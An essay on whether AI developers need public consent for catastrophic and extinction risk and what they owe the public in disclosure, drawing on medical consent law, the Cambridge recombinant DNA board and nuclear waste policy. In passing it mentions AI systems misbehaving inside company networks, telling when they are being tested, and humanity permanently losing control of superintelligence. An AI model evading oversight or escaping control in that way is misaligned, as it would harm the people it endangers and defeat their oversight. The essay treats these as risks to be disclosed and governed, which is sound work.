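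John Locke thought that anyone who travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied that we might as well say that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard. The man could leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning. Someone who objects to the extinction risk from AI has no way to leave at all, because the risk covers everyone on Earth.

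Using the products looks like better evidence of consent, since hundreds of millions of people choose to use chatbots. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, considers a similar defense of digital platforms, that users consented to the platforms' power by accepting the terms and conditions. He objects that one user's consent burdens third parties. For instance, a company can use the data you share to draw conclusions about people who never agreed to share theirs, and you have no authority to consent for them. His more serious objection is that consent changes what a company may do to you only if you had a reasonable alternative, and leaving the digital world altogether is too great a burden to count as one.

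Both objections are stronger for catastrophic risk. A student in Chicago who pays $20 a month for help with her essays contributes a little to the training of the next model, and if that model is dangerous, it endangers a farmer in Bolivia as much as it endangers her. She can't accept the danger for him, and she can't escape it by canceling her subscription. And she agreed only to get help with essays, not to take on this danger. Hansson allows that informed consent may suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees. A hospital can ask how often an AI system misreads X-rays and decline to buy it, so buying it is genuine consent to that product. But the purchase doesn't show whether the hospital's staff accept the risks of superintelligence.

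A subtler version of the market consent argument infers consent from the risks people already take. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer how much danger people accept by comparing accident statistics with the benefits of various activities. He estimated that people tolerate roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from dangers that others impose on them. If people accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year in order to drive, Starr's ratio implies that they would accept about 1 in 10 million from something they did not choose. A 2% chance of extinction spread over ten years is about 1 in 500 a year, which is 20,000 times higher. By this measure, people's everyday behavior is evidence against their consent to AI risk.

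Relying heavily on that calculation would be a mistake, even though it embarrasses the developers. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* examines the same kind of inference for schemes that would deliberately alter the climate to counter global warming, such as spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. Like advanced AI, these schemes would affect practically everyone. Inferring consent from behavior assumes that the risks of very different technologies fit on one objective scale, although the probabilities are often unknown. It also assumes that the values people show when they shop govern their views on public policy and stay the same over time. And it lets whoever interprets the statistics decide for everyone else, which seems a strange result for a theory of consent.

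### What people would agree to

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, for example if they were rational, well informed and ignorant of their own place in society. It doesn't require anyone to actually agree, so developers could easily appeal to it by saying that people who really understood the benefits of AI would want it built.

When an unconscious patient arrives in an emergency room, doctors rely on something like hypothetical consent. They operate because almost anyone would want them to, and because waiting until she wakes up would kill her. Once she is awake, they have to ask. Humanity can also be asked about a shared risk. Asking billions of people is difficult, but that is a reason to consult samples or representatives rather than guess what people would accept.

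Ronald Dworkin made the standard objection in the 1970s, that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. If I would have sold you my painting for $100 last Monday, you can't take it today and leave $100 on the table. Defenders answer that imagining what people would agree to shows which arrangements are reasonable. Wong points out that the reasons for an arrangement are then what justify it, and the imagined consent is redundant. He also doubts that people with different religions and ideas of a good life could agree on the conditions under which to imagine the choice. This is a serious difficulty for AI, because a person who thinks that humanity's purpose is to create minds greater than its own and a person who thinks that this would be blasphemy will not agree on what a "rational" chooser wants.

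The philosopher Philip Kitcher and the political scientist James Fishkin have suggested a more democratic approach. On some scientific questions, where the public can't make use of what scientists know, they propose that policy follow the decision an informed public would have made. In *Science and Informed, Counterfactual, Democratic Consent*, Keren argues that such a decision is at most evidence about which policy is best, and that it isn't a decision by the actual public.

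Hypothetical consent therefore has a modest use. If a few hundred randomly chosen people spent a week studying the evidence and nearly all of them rejected a 2% risk, a developer would have trouble claiming that everyone would agree if they understood it. If nearly all accepted it, the developer would have a good argument for taking the risk, but would still need to present that argument to the rest of the public.

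### Majorities, weights and refusers

Häggström thinks the companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent from the population at large". Even if their plans succeed without catastrophe, he expects the companies to wreak havoc in every sector of the labor market and transform all aspects of society, and he thinks doing this without clear democratic consent is unjust. His remedy is elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand the subject. In August 2025 he wrote that we have none of this. Whether an election could authorize AI development depends on what voters know and, before that, on whether a divided group can consent to anything.

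Grill (2009), in *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, considers this problem in public health measures such as water fluoridation, where nobody can opt out and a minority usually objects. Grill argues that consent justifies more than a vote does. A doctor may not treat an unwilling patient just because other patients voted for it. So a bare majority may not be enough to treat a divided group as having consented, and the more weight we give to individual liberty, the larger the share of consenters we should require.

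Counting votes also ignores why people consent. Grill imagines a policy that removes an unhealthy option which one part of the group hardly ever uses and the other part uses all the time. The first part votes for the policy for the others' own good. However many such votes there are, they would force a restriction on the people who have to live with it. But excluding altruistic votes also gives odd results. Suppose a policy needs 70% of the group to consent out of self-interest. In a community of 24, twenty addicted gamblers want a ban on gambling for their own sake, two people who hardly gamble support it for the gamblers' sake, and two keen gamblers oppose it. The ban passes because 83% support it out of self-interest. If five more people who hardly gamble join the community and all support the ban for the gamblers' sake, the self-interested share falls to 69% and the ban fails.

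AI development reverses the example, because the people who consent would be accepting a danger instead of giving up an option. Older voters might accept a chance of extinction to make their grandchildren prosperous, while the grandchildren would rather be poorer than face that risk. It seems wrong to let many such generous votes outweigh the objections of the people they are meant to help. But ballots don't record motives, so a rule that depended on them would be very hard to apply.

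The philosopher Jukka Varelius defends collective informed consent against the charge that a veto makes no sense for groups. He thinks a veto is appropriate for some group decisions. For others, he would make each person's power over the decision depend on how much she has at stake. He notes that it would be strange to let someone veto the use of land that means nothing to her when others can survive only by using it.

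Weighting each person's say by their stake is attractive for an ordinary project, since the family beside the runway should have more say than someone who flies once a year. But extinction puts everyone's life at stake, so the weights are nearly equal. A farmer in Bolivia would have about as much say as an engineer in San Francisco, which is very far from how anyone makes decisions about AI now. If we measured the stake in years of life instead, a five-year-old with seventy-five years ahead of her would count five times as much as a retiree with fifteen. And if an interest in staying alive is strong enough to justify a veto, everyone has one, and we are back to 800,000 refusals.

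A vote on superintelligence might also destroy the public's ability to withdraw its permission. Lazar compares consent with authorization, the collective act by which people give someone power over them. Both can be withdrawn, and people who have authorized an official need to be able to change their minds. Voters can withdraw permission to sell chatbots, but they could not withdraw permission to build a system that has since taken control. Any vote for such a system would also give up the power to vote on it again. This is a reason to give permission in small steps, each of which leaves the next decision open.

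### The Cambridge board

A city once decided whether to accept a frontier technology. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA research, which involves splicing genes from one organism into another. Some biologists feared that the altered bacteria could infect people and spread. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings that summer, where scientists argued in front of residents. The city council then called for a moratorium of several months on the more hazardous experiments and appointed a board of residents to study the question. Its members included a nurse, a structural engineer and a former mayor, and none of them worked on recombinant DNA.

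After hearing both sides for months, the board unanimously recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under stricter conditions than the federal government required. It wrote that the pursuit of knowledge can't justify exposing the public to risks unless informed citizens are willing to accept them. In February the council turned the recommendations into law. The ordinance applied the federal safety guidelines to all such research in the city, including privately funded work they did not otherwise cover, and set up a city committee to oversee it.

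This answers two of Hansson's worries fairly well. No resident had a veto, but their board rewrote the terms, which gave residents much more say than signing a form would have. It also answers the fear that asking for permission means never getting it, since Cambridge went on to become one of the world's leading centers of biotechnology.

AI lacks most of what made the Cambridge process work. Harvard's laboratory was inside the city, so the council could forbid it. A city that banned the training of AI models would only move the work elsewhere and would still face the risk. New York's council could question four AI companies this October, but none of them needs its permission to train a model. The Cambridge researchers held off while residents deliberated, but no frontier developer has suspended its work while a lay panel decides whether it may continue. The biologists could also offer safeguards,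 such as sealed laboratories and weakened strains of bacteria, and the board could ask whether these were adequate. A similar board on superintelligence would have no such safeguards to examine, since Hubinger concedes that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

In the Cambridge case, about 100,000 people gave permission, through their representatives, for a risk that extended to their neighbors. A dangerous microbe could have spread to Boston and Somerville, whose residents had no seats on the board. If a similar group gave permission for the risks of AI, the people exposed without a say would be most of the human race.

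### People who cannot be asked

About two billion people are under fifteen. Parents can consent to medical treatment on their children's behalf, but their authority has limits that would also apply to AI risk. Courts order blood transfusions for the children of Jehovah's Witnesses, who may refuse them only for themselves. American rules on research generally let parents enroll a child in a study with substantial risks only if the child can expect a direct benefit. By these standards, a parent who wants a cure for her own illness can't accept a 2% risk of death for her healthy daughter. She could accept it only if the risk were in the daughter's own interest. Frick's test already requires this, so the mother's permission adds nothing.

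Wong calls it an "impossible requirement" to obtain consent from future people, who do not yet exist. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) discusses the claim that altering heritable genes is right or wrong because of what future generations would consent to. He thinks this debate is confused, and that informed consent gives no reason to restrict the practice. Something similar seems true of AI. Future people have not consented to our building superintelligence, to our abandoning it, or to any other choice that shapes their world. Their interests still matter enormously, but consent is the wrong way to protect them.

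The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues that permanent burial of nuclear waste can't meet the standard of informed consent, because nobody can reliably describe the risks over thousands of years and most of the people exposed to them are not yet born. She favors storing the waste where people can monitor and retrieve it, so that later generations can still decide for themselves. Applied to AI, her reasoning would favor delay and reversible steps over an irreversible gamble, though Aaronson would rightly point out that delay harms people too.

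Nuclear waste also shows how easily a larger group can overrule the people who live with a risk. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study for a national repository, and the state fought the plan for years. In 2002 the governor formally objected, as the law allowed, and Congress overrode him within months. Nevadans at least had senators who could vote against the plan. Nearly four-fifths of humanity lives outside the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, and has no vote in either country. An American election decided entirely on AI would give a voice to about 4% of the world's people. Foreign governments could give a kind of collective consent by negotiating a treaty on their citizens' behalf, but some of those governments were never elected, and the smaller ones have little bargaining power.

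### Permission without a veto

Defenders of AI development could reply with Wong's argument that a technology isn't illegitimate just because people can't decide on it directly, since there is more than one model of consent. People's politics tend to shape which model they prefer. A believer in direct democracy wants explicit consent, an admirer of markets treats purchases as evidence of consent, and someone comfortable with hierarchy may accept hypothetical consent to an institution. Wong is right that nobody should assume explicit consent is the only kind that counts, but AI developers don't have the other kinds either. Customers have bought chatbots, not superintelligence, and no institution that represents the people exposed has approved the risk.

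Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, whose work Wong discusses, dropped their call for informed consent to geoengineering experiments. They proposed instead that the decision be made by legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. This standard removes the individual veto, but it would still be extremely hard for an AI company to meet.

A risk can require permission even when nobody could obtain everyone's consent to it. When not everyone can have a veto, societies ordinarily require a permit, a vote or a treaty rather than letting the person who profits from the danger decide alone. A mining company doesn't need the signature of each villager downstream, but it usually does need a permit, which officials can refuse. Similarly, no government has ever had the consent of everyone a war would endanger, but that doesn't allow a private citizen with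 an army to start one.

Even a collective refusal might not be final. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that the consent of states and their citizens to solar geoengineering can be overridden. Overriding a refusal could be right in an emergency, such as a pandemic that only a new AI system could stop. The race between AI companies is a much weaker justification, because the companies created it. A developer that claims an emergency is asking to override a refusal, so people must first have had the chance to refuse.

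## Why information may be owed when consent is impossible

According to step 4, if developers go ahead without giving anyone the chance to refuse, the people exposed to the risk should at least be told the truth about it. This inference, from a lack of consent to a duty to inform, often fails in ordinary life. A burglar who can't get the owner's permission should stay out of the house, and it would be odd to say that he must at least send her accurate information about the burglary. Defenders of step 4 can offer five explanations of what telling people would achieve. These differ in how much developers would have to reveal, and some fail if the people who are told the truth can't act on it.

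### What remains of consent

The simplest explanation is that information is the part of consent people can still have. *Ethical issues in biomedical research using electronic health records* reports that the bioethicist Neal Dickert and his colleagues divide consent into seven functions, and that they list making research transparent separately from letting people control it.

Emergency medicine separates the duty to inform from the need for consent. Researchers comparing treatments for cardiac arrest can't ask an unconscious patient for permission and often can't find her family in time. Many doctors accept such trials without consent, but the researchers still owe the patient an explanation afterward. *Informed Consent* takes this as a sign that consent is a set of requirements, some of which apply even when others can't be met. American rules also require researchers to consult the local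 community and publicize the trial's risks before it starts. In the mid-2000s, ambulance crews in several states gave PolyHeme, an experimental blood substitute, to badly injured people under these rules. Residents could opt out by wearing a bracelet.

Because of the bracelet, the publicity gave residents a choice, which weakens the analogy with AI. A patient who learns afterward that she was in a trial can also ask for follow-up care or complain. Researchers who notify people without offering a choice often meet resistance. *Empirical research related to the ethics of pragmatic clinical trials*, a review of studies, found that notification alone raised concerns about trust, especially when a trial affected individual treatment.

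The idea of a remainder also has a logical gap. If information mattered only because it made a choice possible, it would lose its value once the choice was gone, as a train timetable does when the station closes. The idea therefore needs some other reason to explain why people who can't choose should be told anything. If it did work, it would support very broad disclosure, covering everything a volunteer in a study would hear about purposes, risks and alternatives. This would include what Bromwich and Rid, in *Can informed consent to research be adapted to risk?*, call "known unknowns", such as the possibility of side effects that nobody has identified.

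### Protection

Information that lets people protect themselves has to be specific, timely and practical. A woman who knows that the tank at the end of her street holds chlorine can go upstairs if it leaks, because chlorine is heavier than air. A hospital that learns that a new AI model can break into its type of records system can install a fix and keep paper copies, but a general statement that AI is dangerous doesn't help the hospital.

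Even a warning that most people ignore can be worth giving. Suppose an AI-assisted attack would give each person in a city of a million a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, so that about 1,000 people would die. If one resident in twenty prepares because of a warning, and preparing halves their risk of dying, the warning saves about 25 lives.

Nobody can prepare for extinction in this way. But people who can't change an outcome may still be able to change what they do before it. A man with untreatable cancer can decide whether to keep working, and *Informed Consent* treats hiding a grim prognosis to keep up a patient's hopes as deceit. To make similar decisions about AI, people would need to know how likely extinction is and when it might happen. A doctor can estimate how long a patient will live from records of other patients with the same disease, but nobody has such records for superintelligence.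 So the interest in protection gives people a strong claim to details about smaller disasters but only a weak claim to forecasts of extinction.

### Objecting, organizing and voting

Citizens who can't individually stop a company from training a model can together elect a government that will. *Putting Public Health Ethics into Practice* recommends a democratically legitimate public decision where individual consent is impossible, as with fluoride in tap water, and calls for good information about benefits and harms. The public needs that information to take part in the decision.

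Bromwich and Rid describe how withholding information can become a way to control people. A researcher who leaves out a fact that might change a volunteer's mind has controlled the volunteer's decision, even if unintentionally. Similarly, a company that publishes its reassuring test results and withholds the alarming ones controls part of what voters decide.

This purpose calls for information about the decision more than about each person's danger. Voters would want to know whether narrower systems could deliver most of the benefits, whether the company has kept to its own safety rules, and who has the power to halt a training run. Lazar argues that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole. They don't have to explain every decision to every citizen, as long as they could do so on request in terms a reasonably competent citizen could follow. On this view,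 a developer could meet much of the demand for information by answering legislators, journalists and independent researchers.

People who couldn't influence the outcome even by acting together couldn't use information about AI's dangers. But an AI company should be slow to assume this, because people can't organize against a danger they haven't heard about, and the company's silence may help keep them powerless. A voter in Ohio plainly has some chance of affecting American policy, while a farmer in Bolivia has a chance only through his government, which other governments may ignore. If the only reason to inform people is that they might act together, AI companies owe the farmer less than the voter, which is uncomfortable because both face the same danger.

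### Respect for people's judgment

The farmer has a better claim to the information if withholding it is insulting in itself. A captain whose controls have failed might know that the plane will crash in twenty minutes and that no passenger can help. He might say nothing because panic would ruin the small chance of a survivable landing, or because he doesn't think it matters what the passengers would want to know. He treats them with contempt only in the second case.

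The reason for a company's silence matters in the same way. A company insults nobody by withholding a test result because criminals could use it, but if it withholds the result because people who saw it would demand a halt, it treats their judgment as an obstacle. Lazar adds that equality depends partly on people being able to tell how those in power treat them, so even a ruler who governs well in secret doesn't treat his subjects as equals. Respect therefore requires an honest account of what the company has decided and why, including why it keeps some things secret, but not the secrets themselves. People who can do nothing with the truth have this claim too, because the insult doesn't depend on whether they could have acted on it.

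But governments run health campaigns without explaining much to anyone, and few people feel insulted. The defender can answer that the stakes of these campaigns are modest and that the officials behind them answer to voters. It is harder to say what respect requires. Medical ethics usually takes it to mean respect for autonomy, but the British philosopher Onora O'Neill finds this unhelpful because writers use "autonomy" for so many things, including liberty, dignity and self-knowledge. In *Some limits of informed consent*, she also points out that consent procedures protect timid and conventional choices as much as independent ones. *Is respect for autonomy defensible?* accepts her criticism but finds her own account of consent inadequate.

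### Misleading silence

O'Neill argues that informed consent matters because it gives people reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced them. On this view, doctors would have a duty not to deceive even if consent forms didn't exist, so the duty remains when consent is impossible.

People can deceive without saying anything false. Suppose the seller of a house tells a buyer that an inspector looked at the roof last spring, but omits that the inspector condemned it. Perhaps the seller has no general duty to talk about the roof, but once he reassures the buyer, he has to tell him what the inspector found. If William Saunders's account of OpenAI is accurate, the company's public assurances about security were misleading in the same way.

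The duty not to mislead requires a company to disclose only what listeners need to correct a false impression, and a company could sometimes meet it by withdrawing the misleading reassurance. A developer that never reassured anyone would owe nothing on this ground. Many developers warn the public loudly, but a company could warn about future systems while being misleadingly reassuring about the one it is selling. Exaggeration can mislead too, so a company that overstates the danger to make its product sound powerful also has a false impression to correct.

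The duty not to lie holds no matter how helpless the listener is. Doctors may sometimes withhold facts that would harm a patient, but *Informed Consent* says they still may not tell outright lies.

### No choice, no point

In medicine, doctors disclose information so that patients can make decisions. They don't need to explain a disease to a patient who specializes in it, because she already knows enough to decide. Bromwich and Rid say that researchers must disclose the facts they have reason to believe would be relevant to a volunteer's decision about joining a study. If there is no decision to make, nothing meets this standard. An AI developer would have no way to tell whether to publish its model's hacking scores, its electricity use or its chief executive's private fears. Disclosure might also frighten people without benefiting them, and many patients would rather not think about risks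 they can do little about.

The value of information about a risk depends on what the person who receives it can do. A patient considering heart surgery can refuse the operation. A woman who lives near a plant with a chlorine tank can't close the plant, but she can learn the evacuation route, sell her house at a loss, join a lawsuit or lobby the officials who renew the plant's permit. A citizen exposed to the risk of extinction from AI can't refuse the danger or move away from it. She is nearly helpless on her own and can only join other people in pressing governments.

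The developer can judge what to disclose by what citizens need to know to decide which rules to support, just as the patient needs to know the odds of surviving the operation and the woman near the tank needs to know what is in it. The hacking scores qualify, since a legislature could limit the sale of models that score too high. The executive's fears qualify only if he knows something that lawmakers don't.

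The objection would be much stronger if the danger came from nature. If astronomers found a comet that nobody could deflect, the only reasons to tell the public would be that people would want to spend their last months differently and that hiding the truth would show contempt for them. But people are building superintelligence and could stop. Citizens are helpless because of how governments and companies now make decisions, and information could help them change that.

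Disclosure can also help people who never read it. *Informed Consent* describes consent forms so long that patients stop understanding them. Leaving out some serious risks would make the forms clearer, but this seems wrong, perhaps because a full list makes researchers easier to hold accountable. However, an AI developer could be held accountable by reporting only to an inspector, so accountability alone doesn't show that the information must reach the public.

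### Consent as a waiver

A different criticism challenges the idea that information is a detachable part of consent. Manson and O'Neill argue in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) that consent sets aside particular rights, prohibitions and obligations. Normally nobody may cut you open. When you agree to an appendectomy, you set aside that prohibition for one surgeon and one operation, and she still may not take a kidney. You need information to know which protection you are giving up.

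The waiver can cover less than the person asking for it assumes. At Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool, some parents agreed to the removal of tissue from their dead children, then discovered that the hospital had kept whole organs. Organs consist of tissue, but the parents said they had never agreed to this. O'Neill thinks they were right as a point of logic, because agreeing to something under one description doesn't commit you to everything that follows from it.

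*How to rethink informed consent*, a chapter of Manson and O'Neill's book, criticizes describing information as something that flows from one person to another. This description draws attention to the message and hides the act of communicating. If they are right, a developer that publishes a risk report hasn't partly obtained the public's consent. The public has waived nothing, so its claim not to be endangered is as strong as before. This defeats the argument that information is what remains of consent, unless something else explains why information matters. It doesn't affect the argument from deception, because people owe each other honesty before anyone consents to anything.

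Their view also affects how a developer should inform people. An ordinary reader may learn nothing from two hundred pages of jargon, even if every fact is in them. O'Neill recommends giving patients a limited amount of accurate information and easy ways to ask for more, so that they control how much they receive and can check that nobody is deceiving them. She designed this for people who can also withdraw their consent, and she says that consent procedures are "useless for selecting public health policies", which have to be the same for everyone. But citizens with no veto could still use more detailed information to check whether a company's short summary is honest.

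### Whether anyone has to understand

If informing people means making them understand, developers could argue that they can't do it. Medicine doesn't reliably achieve this either. Bromwich and Rid cite an interview study in which nearly a quarter of participants in clinical research (63 of 263) said the research carried no risk. They conclude that researchers must explain clearly and answer questions honestly, but needn't ensure that volunteers understand everything they are told. Researchers may not, however, accept agreement from someone who is substantially ignorant of what they are agreeing to.

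In the University of Oxford seminar talk *Waiver or Understanding*, the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan argues that patients can't both have a right to waive the standard disclosure and be required to understand it. A dying woman whose last hope is a clinical trial might decide to enroll and ask the doctors not to tell her the detailed odds, because she fears they would scare her out of it. Sreenivasan thinks this can be a reasonable exercise of her autonomy. If it is, her consent can be valid without her understanding the odds.

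If, as Sreenivasan argues, a fair opportunity to understand is enough, the public's weak grasp of machine learning doesn't justify silence about AI. But his argument doesn't let developers assume that an uninterested public has waived disclosure. The dying woman knows that her doctors have information and chooses not to hear it. Most people have made no such choice about AI, and one person's lack of interest can't waive another's claim to the information.

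### A warned victim is still a victim

A man doesn't gain the right to shoot across a public footpath by putting up a sign saying he will. If he hits a walker who read the sign, he wrongs her just as he would wrong a walker who missed it.

A warning can shift responsibility to the people warned when they can avoid the danger. When a ski resort ropes off a slope because of avalanche danger, a skier who ducks under the rope has much less to complain about if the snow buries him, because the resort had good reason to close the slope and he could easily have stayed on another one. An AI developer that warns people about extinction can't offer them a safer place to go, so they don't accept the danger by carrying on with their lives.

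O'Neill notes that institutions increasingly seek informed consent to protect themselves against accusations and lawsuits. Developers might be tempted to use warnings the same way, pointing after a disaster to a report that mentioned the risk. Suppose one company announces that its next model carries a 2% chance of human extinction, and another conceals a 0.1% chance. The candid company imposes twenty times as much risk. The secretive company also does wrong by hiding the danger, but anyone forced to choose which company goes ahead should choose the secretive one.

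A developer with an excellent reason for imposing a risk would still owe people an explanation. Lazar argues that a good enough purpose can override objections to unaccountable power, but that the objections leave a moral residue. A company that trained a dangerous model to stop a pandemic might have acted rightly but should still tell the people it endangered what it did.

Disclosure can lead to permission indirectly. A legislature that had studied a developer's test results might license the next training run on strict conditions. Any permission the company had would come from that license, which would carry more weight because the legislators knew what they were licensing. The legislature might also refuse, and a company that went ahead anyway could no longer claim that nobody had objected.

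## What the public would need to be told and what it understands

A voter or legislator deciding which AI rules to support couldn't use everything a developer knows. A single training run produces more records than anyone could read, and most of them don't matter to the public. Courts have had to settle a similar question about how much doctors must tell their patients, since doctors can't tell them everything.

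### Who decides what matters

In 1959 the surgeon William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old with back pain. About 1% of these operations end in paralysis. Spence didn't mention this, and when Canterbury's mother asked, he told her that the operation was no more serious than any other. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed and became paralyzed from the waist down, and he later sued.

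When *Canterbury v Spence* was decided in 1972, most American courts judged a doctor's disclosure by what other doctors usually told their patients. A surgeon who hid a risk was legally safe as long as his colleagues hid it too. The federal appeals court in *Canterbury* rejected this standard because the patient is the one who has to decide, and it held that doctors must disclose every material risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position "would be likely to attach significance to" it when deciding about the treatment. Doctors don't have to list every remote danger, or dangers that everybody knows about, such as infection, but a very small chance of death may well be material.

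British courts deferred to professional custom for longer. Nadine Montgomery was diabetic and expecting a large baby, so there was a 9–10% chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician made a practice of not mentioning this risk because women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was severely injured by lack of oxygen. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled for the mother. It said that the likelihood of a complication is a medical question, but that whether the patient should hear about it depends on what she values.

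The British judges also adopted a rule from Australia that a risk is material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. In the Australian case, a woman who was already blind in one eye had an operation that carried a risk of about 1 in 14,000 to her good eye. Most patients might not care about a risk that small, but she could have lost her remaining sight.

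If professional custom were the standard for AI, a developer would only have to tell the public as much as its competitors did. If every company kept quiet about its accidents, that would be acceptable. The reasonable-person standard would require developers to disclose what a reasonable person would need to know, even if the industry doesn't usually disclose it. Developers would still be the best judges of how often a model misbehaves, but not of whether the public should be told.

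The second part of the British test can apply to groups, though not to eight billion people one at a time. If a company learns that its new model is unusually good at breaking into the control systems of water utilities, the utilities have a stronger claim to hear about it than the average voter does.

The UK Supreme Court also considered the excuse that nobody asked, which AI companies might use too. Lower courts had held that Montgomery's worries about the birth were too general to oblige her doctor to explain the risks. The Supreme Court called this a reversal of logic, because the patients who know least are the least able to ask precise questions. A city council likewise can't ask an AI company about a test it has never heard of.

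The medical standard can help define what AI developers should disclose, but it is a poor model for enforcement. In an American negligence case, a patient can win only if the undisclosed risk has caused harm. Nobody could sue after extinction, so lawsuits can't force developers to disclose that risk.

### Sorting the candidates

Incidents have the best claim to be material, because they have already happened and don't need to be forecast. Near misses count too. Someone choosing an airline would want to know that two of its planes almost collided last month. Similarly, a voter choosing between self-regulation and compulsory inspections can learn from incidents whether the companies' own controls work.

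Test results are material only with their context. Suppose a company reports that its model broke into a simulated bank in 60% of attempts. A legislator can't do much with this figure unless she knows how the previous model did, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the model could tell it was being tested. She also needs to know about the tests the company didn't report. If two of its forty tests went badly, those two are the most material.

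A company might use a new AI model for months before releasing it, to write code and run experiments, and during that time someone could steal the model or it could misbehave on the company's own network. People easily overlook this internal use because they think of a product as dangerous only once it is on sale. If the most dangerous systems are already running inside the companies, a permit required before each release would come too late. Legislators debating such a requirement can see this only if they know about the internal use.

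The public needs to know that a security weakness exists, how long it lasted and what it exposed, but not how to exploit it. Saunders's testimony about OpenAI's access controls met this standard because he didn't explain how to get past them.

Planned capabilities are material because laws take years to pass. Telling the public about a dangerous kind of system after a company has built it may be useless, as telling Montgomery about caesareans after the birth would have been. Plans are less reliable than test results because plans change and companies have reasons to exaggerate them to investors. A company could still say what it is trying to build and what it would do if it succeeded sooner than expected.

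Insiders' own probability estimates are the most difficult case. A reasonable person would consider it significant that a company's safety researchers think its work might kill everyone. But an estimate is an opinion about a risk. If a surgeon privately believes that an operation is five times as dangerous as the textbooks say, her patient would want to know this and why she believes it. The bad results she has seen would be more useful to him than her number. Similarly, the public should care more about an insider's reasons than about his percentage. The percentage is better evidence about the companies themselves. Someone deciding whether to trust their voluntary promises can reasonably consider that the people making them think the product might be fatal.

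All six kinds of information are mostly about hazards. According to *Canterbury v Spence*, a patient also needs to hear about the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment. For AI, this means developers should say what they know about safer ways to get the same benefits and about what the world would lose by waiting.

### Stating a risk that experts dispute

In September 2026 a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, drew over 110 million views on X. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected insiders' estimates in response. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. In 2025 Amodei put the chance that things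 go "really, really badly" at 25%. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said "at least 10%" in one of this year's video testimonies.

These numbers are less comparable than they look. Hubinger's estimate covers only the period up to a set date. The outcome Amodei described could include disasters that most people would survive, and Nanda gave only a minimum. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that month, gave no number, but he wrote that if we build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects us to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die.

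Christiano's statement is useful because it identifies what would have to change, which a bare percentage can hide. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that someone builds superintelligence this decade and an 80% chance that it would then kill everyone. Another thinks there is an 80% chance that someone builds it and a 20% chance that it would then kill everyone. Both would report a 16% chance of extinction, but the first thinks that superintelligence would probably kill everyone if built, and the second thinks that it probably wouldn't. Voters need to know which of these views is behind the figure.

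Skeptics rarely give numbers, so a journalist who collects percentages will get most of them from worried people. Abbass, as we saw, calls percentage estimates unscientific. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article about assessing risks in public, quotes a *Nature* editorial that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and a *Washington Post* article that called the risk "purely hypothetical". A skeptic who refuses to name a figure could still say whether 10% is too high by a factor of ten or ten thousand.

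Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't produce a neutral figure, because the result depends on the kind of average and on how much weight each group gets. Suppose half of them say 10% and half say 1 in 10,000. The ordinary average is about 5%, while the geometric mean, which multiplies the two numbers and takes the square root, is about 0.3%. If you think each group is equally likely to be right, your own chance of dying is about 5%, and it would hardly change if the skeptics said one in a billion. If you think the worried group has only a 1 in 10 chance of being right, your chance is about 1%.

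A company would do better to describe the disagreement directly. It could say that some researchers who build these systems think there is more than a 1 in 10 chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, that others who know the field think the danger is imaginary, and that nobody has a reliable way to tell who is right. If the company doesn't yet have a plan for controlling a system much more capable than people, it could say that too. Such a statement takes a minute to read, and it fits the British judges' view that percentages alone can't settle whether a risk is material, because the nature of the harm, the benefits and the alternatives also matter.

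Axios argues that researchers speak a "probabilistic dialect" that sounds foreign to most people. Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outside, people hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Whether the public has misunderstood depends on what the researcher means. Hubinger said he was in earnest, so people who were alarmed understood him correctly. Researchers who have no idea how large the risk is should say so instead of saying 10%.

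Comparing the estimate with a familiar risk can help people understand it. If the danger is spread evenly, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, roughly ninety times the average American's annual chance of dying in a traffic accident.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Companies and scientists often worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit how little they know. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants and one on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first experiment, people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure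 was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

Across the four online experiments, expressing the uncertainty in a sentence reduced trust in the figure by about 0.55 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), a moderate effect. Giving a range reduced it by only 0.15 and had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the figure. In the BBC experiment, which used a real article about unemployment, readers who saw that the rate was 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. The pattern also held for immigration, a subject on which British opinion is divided.

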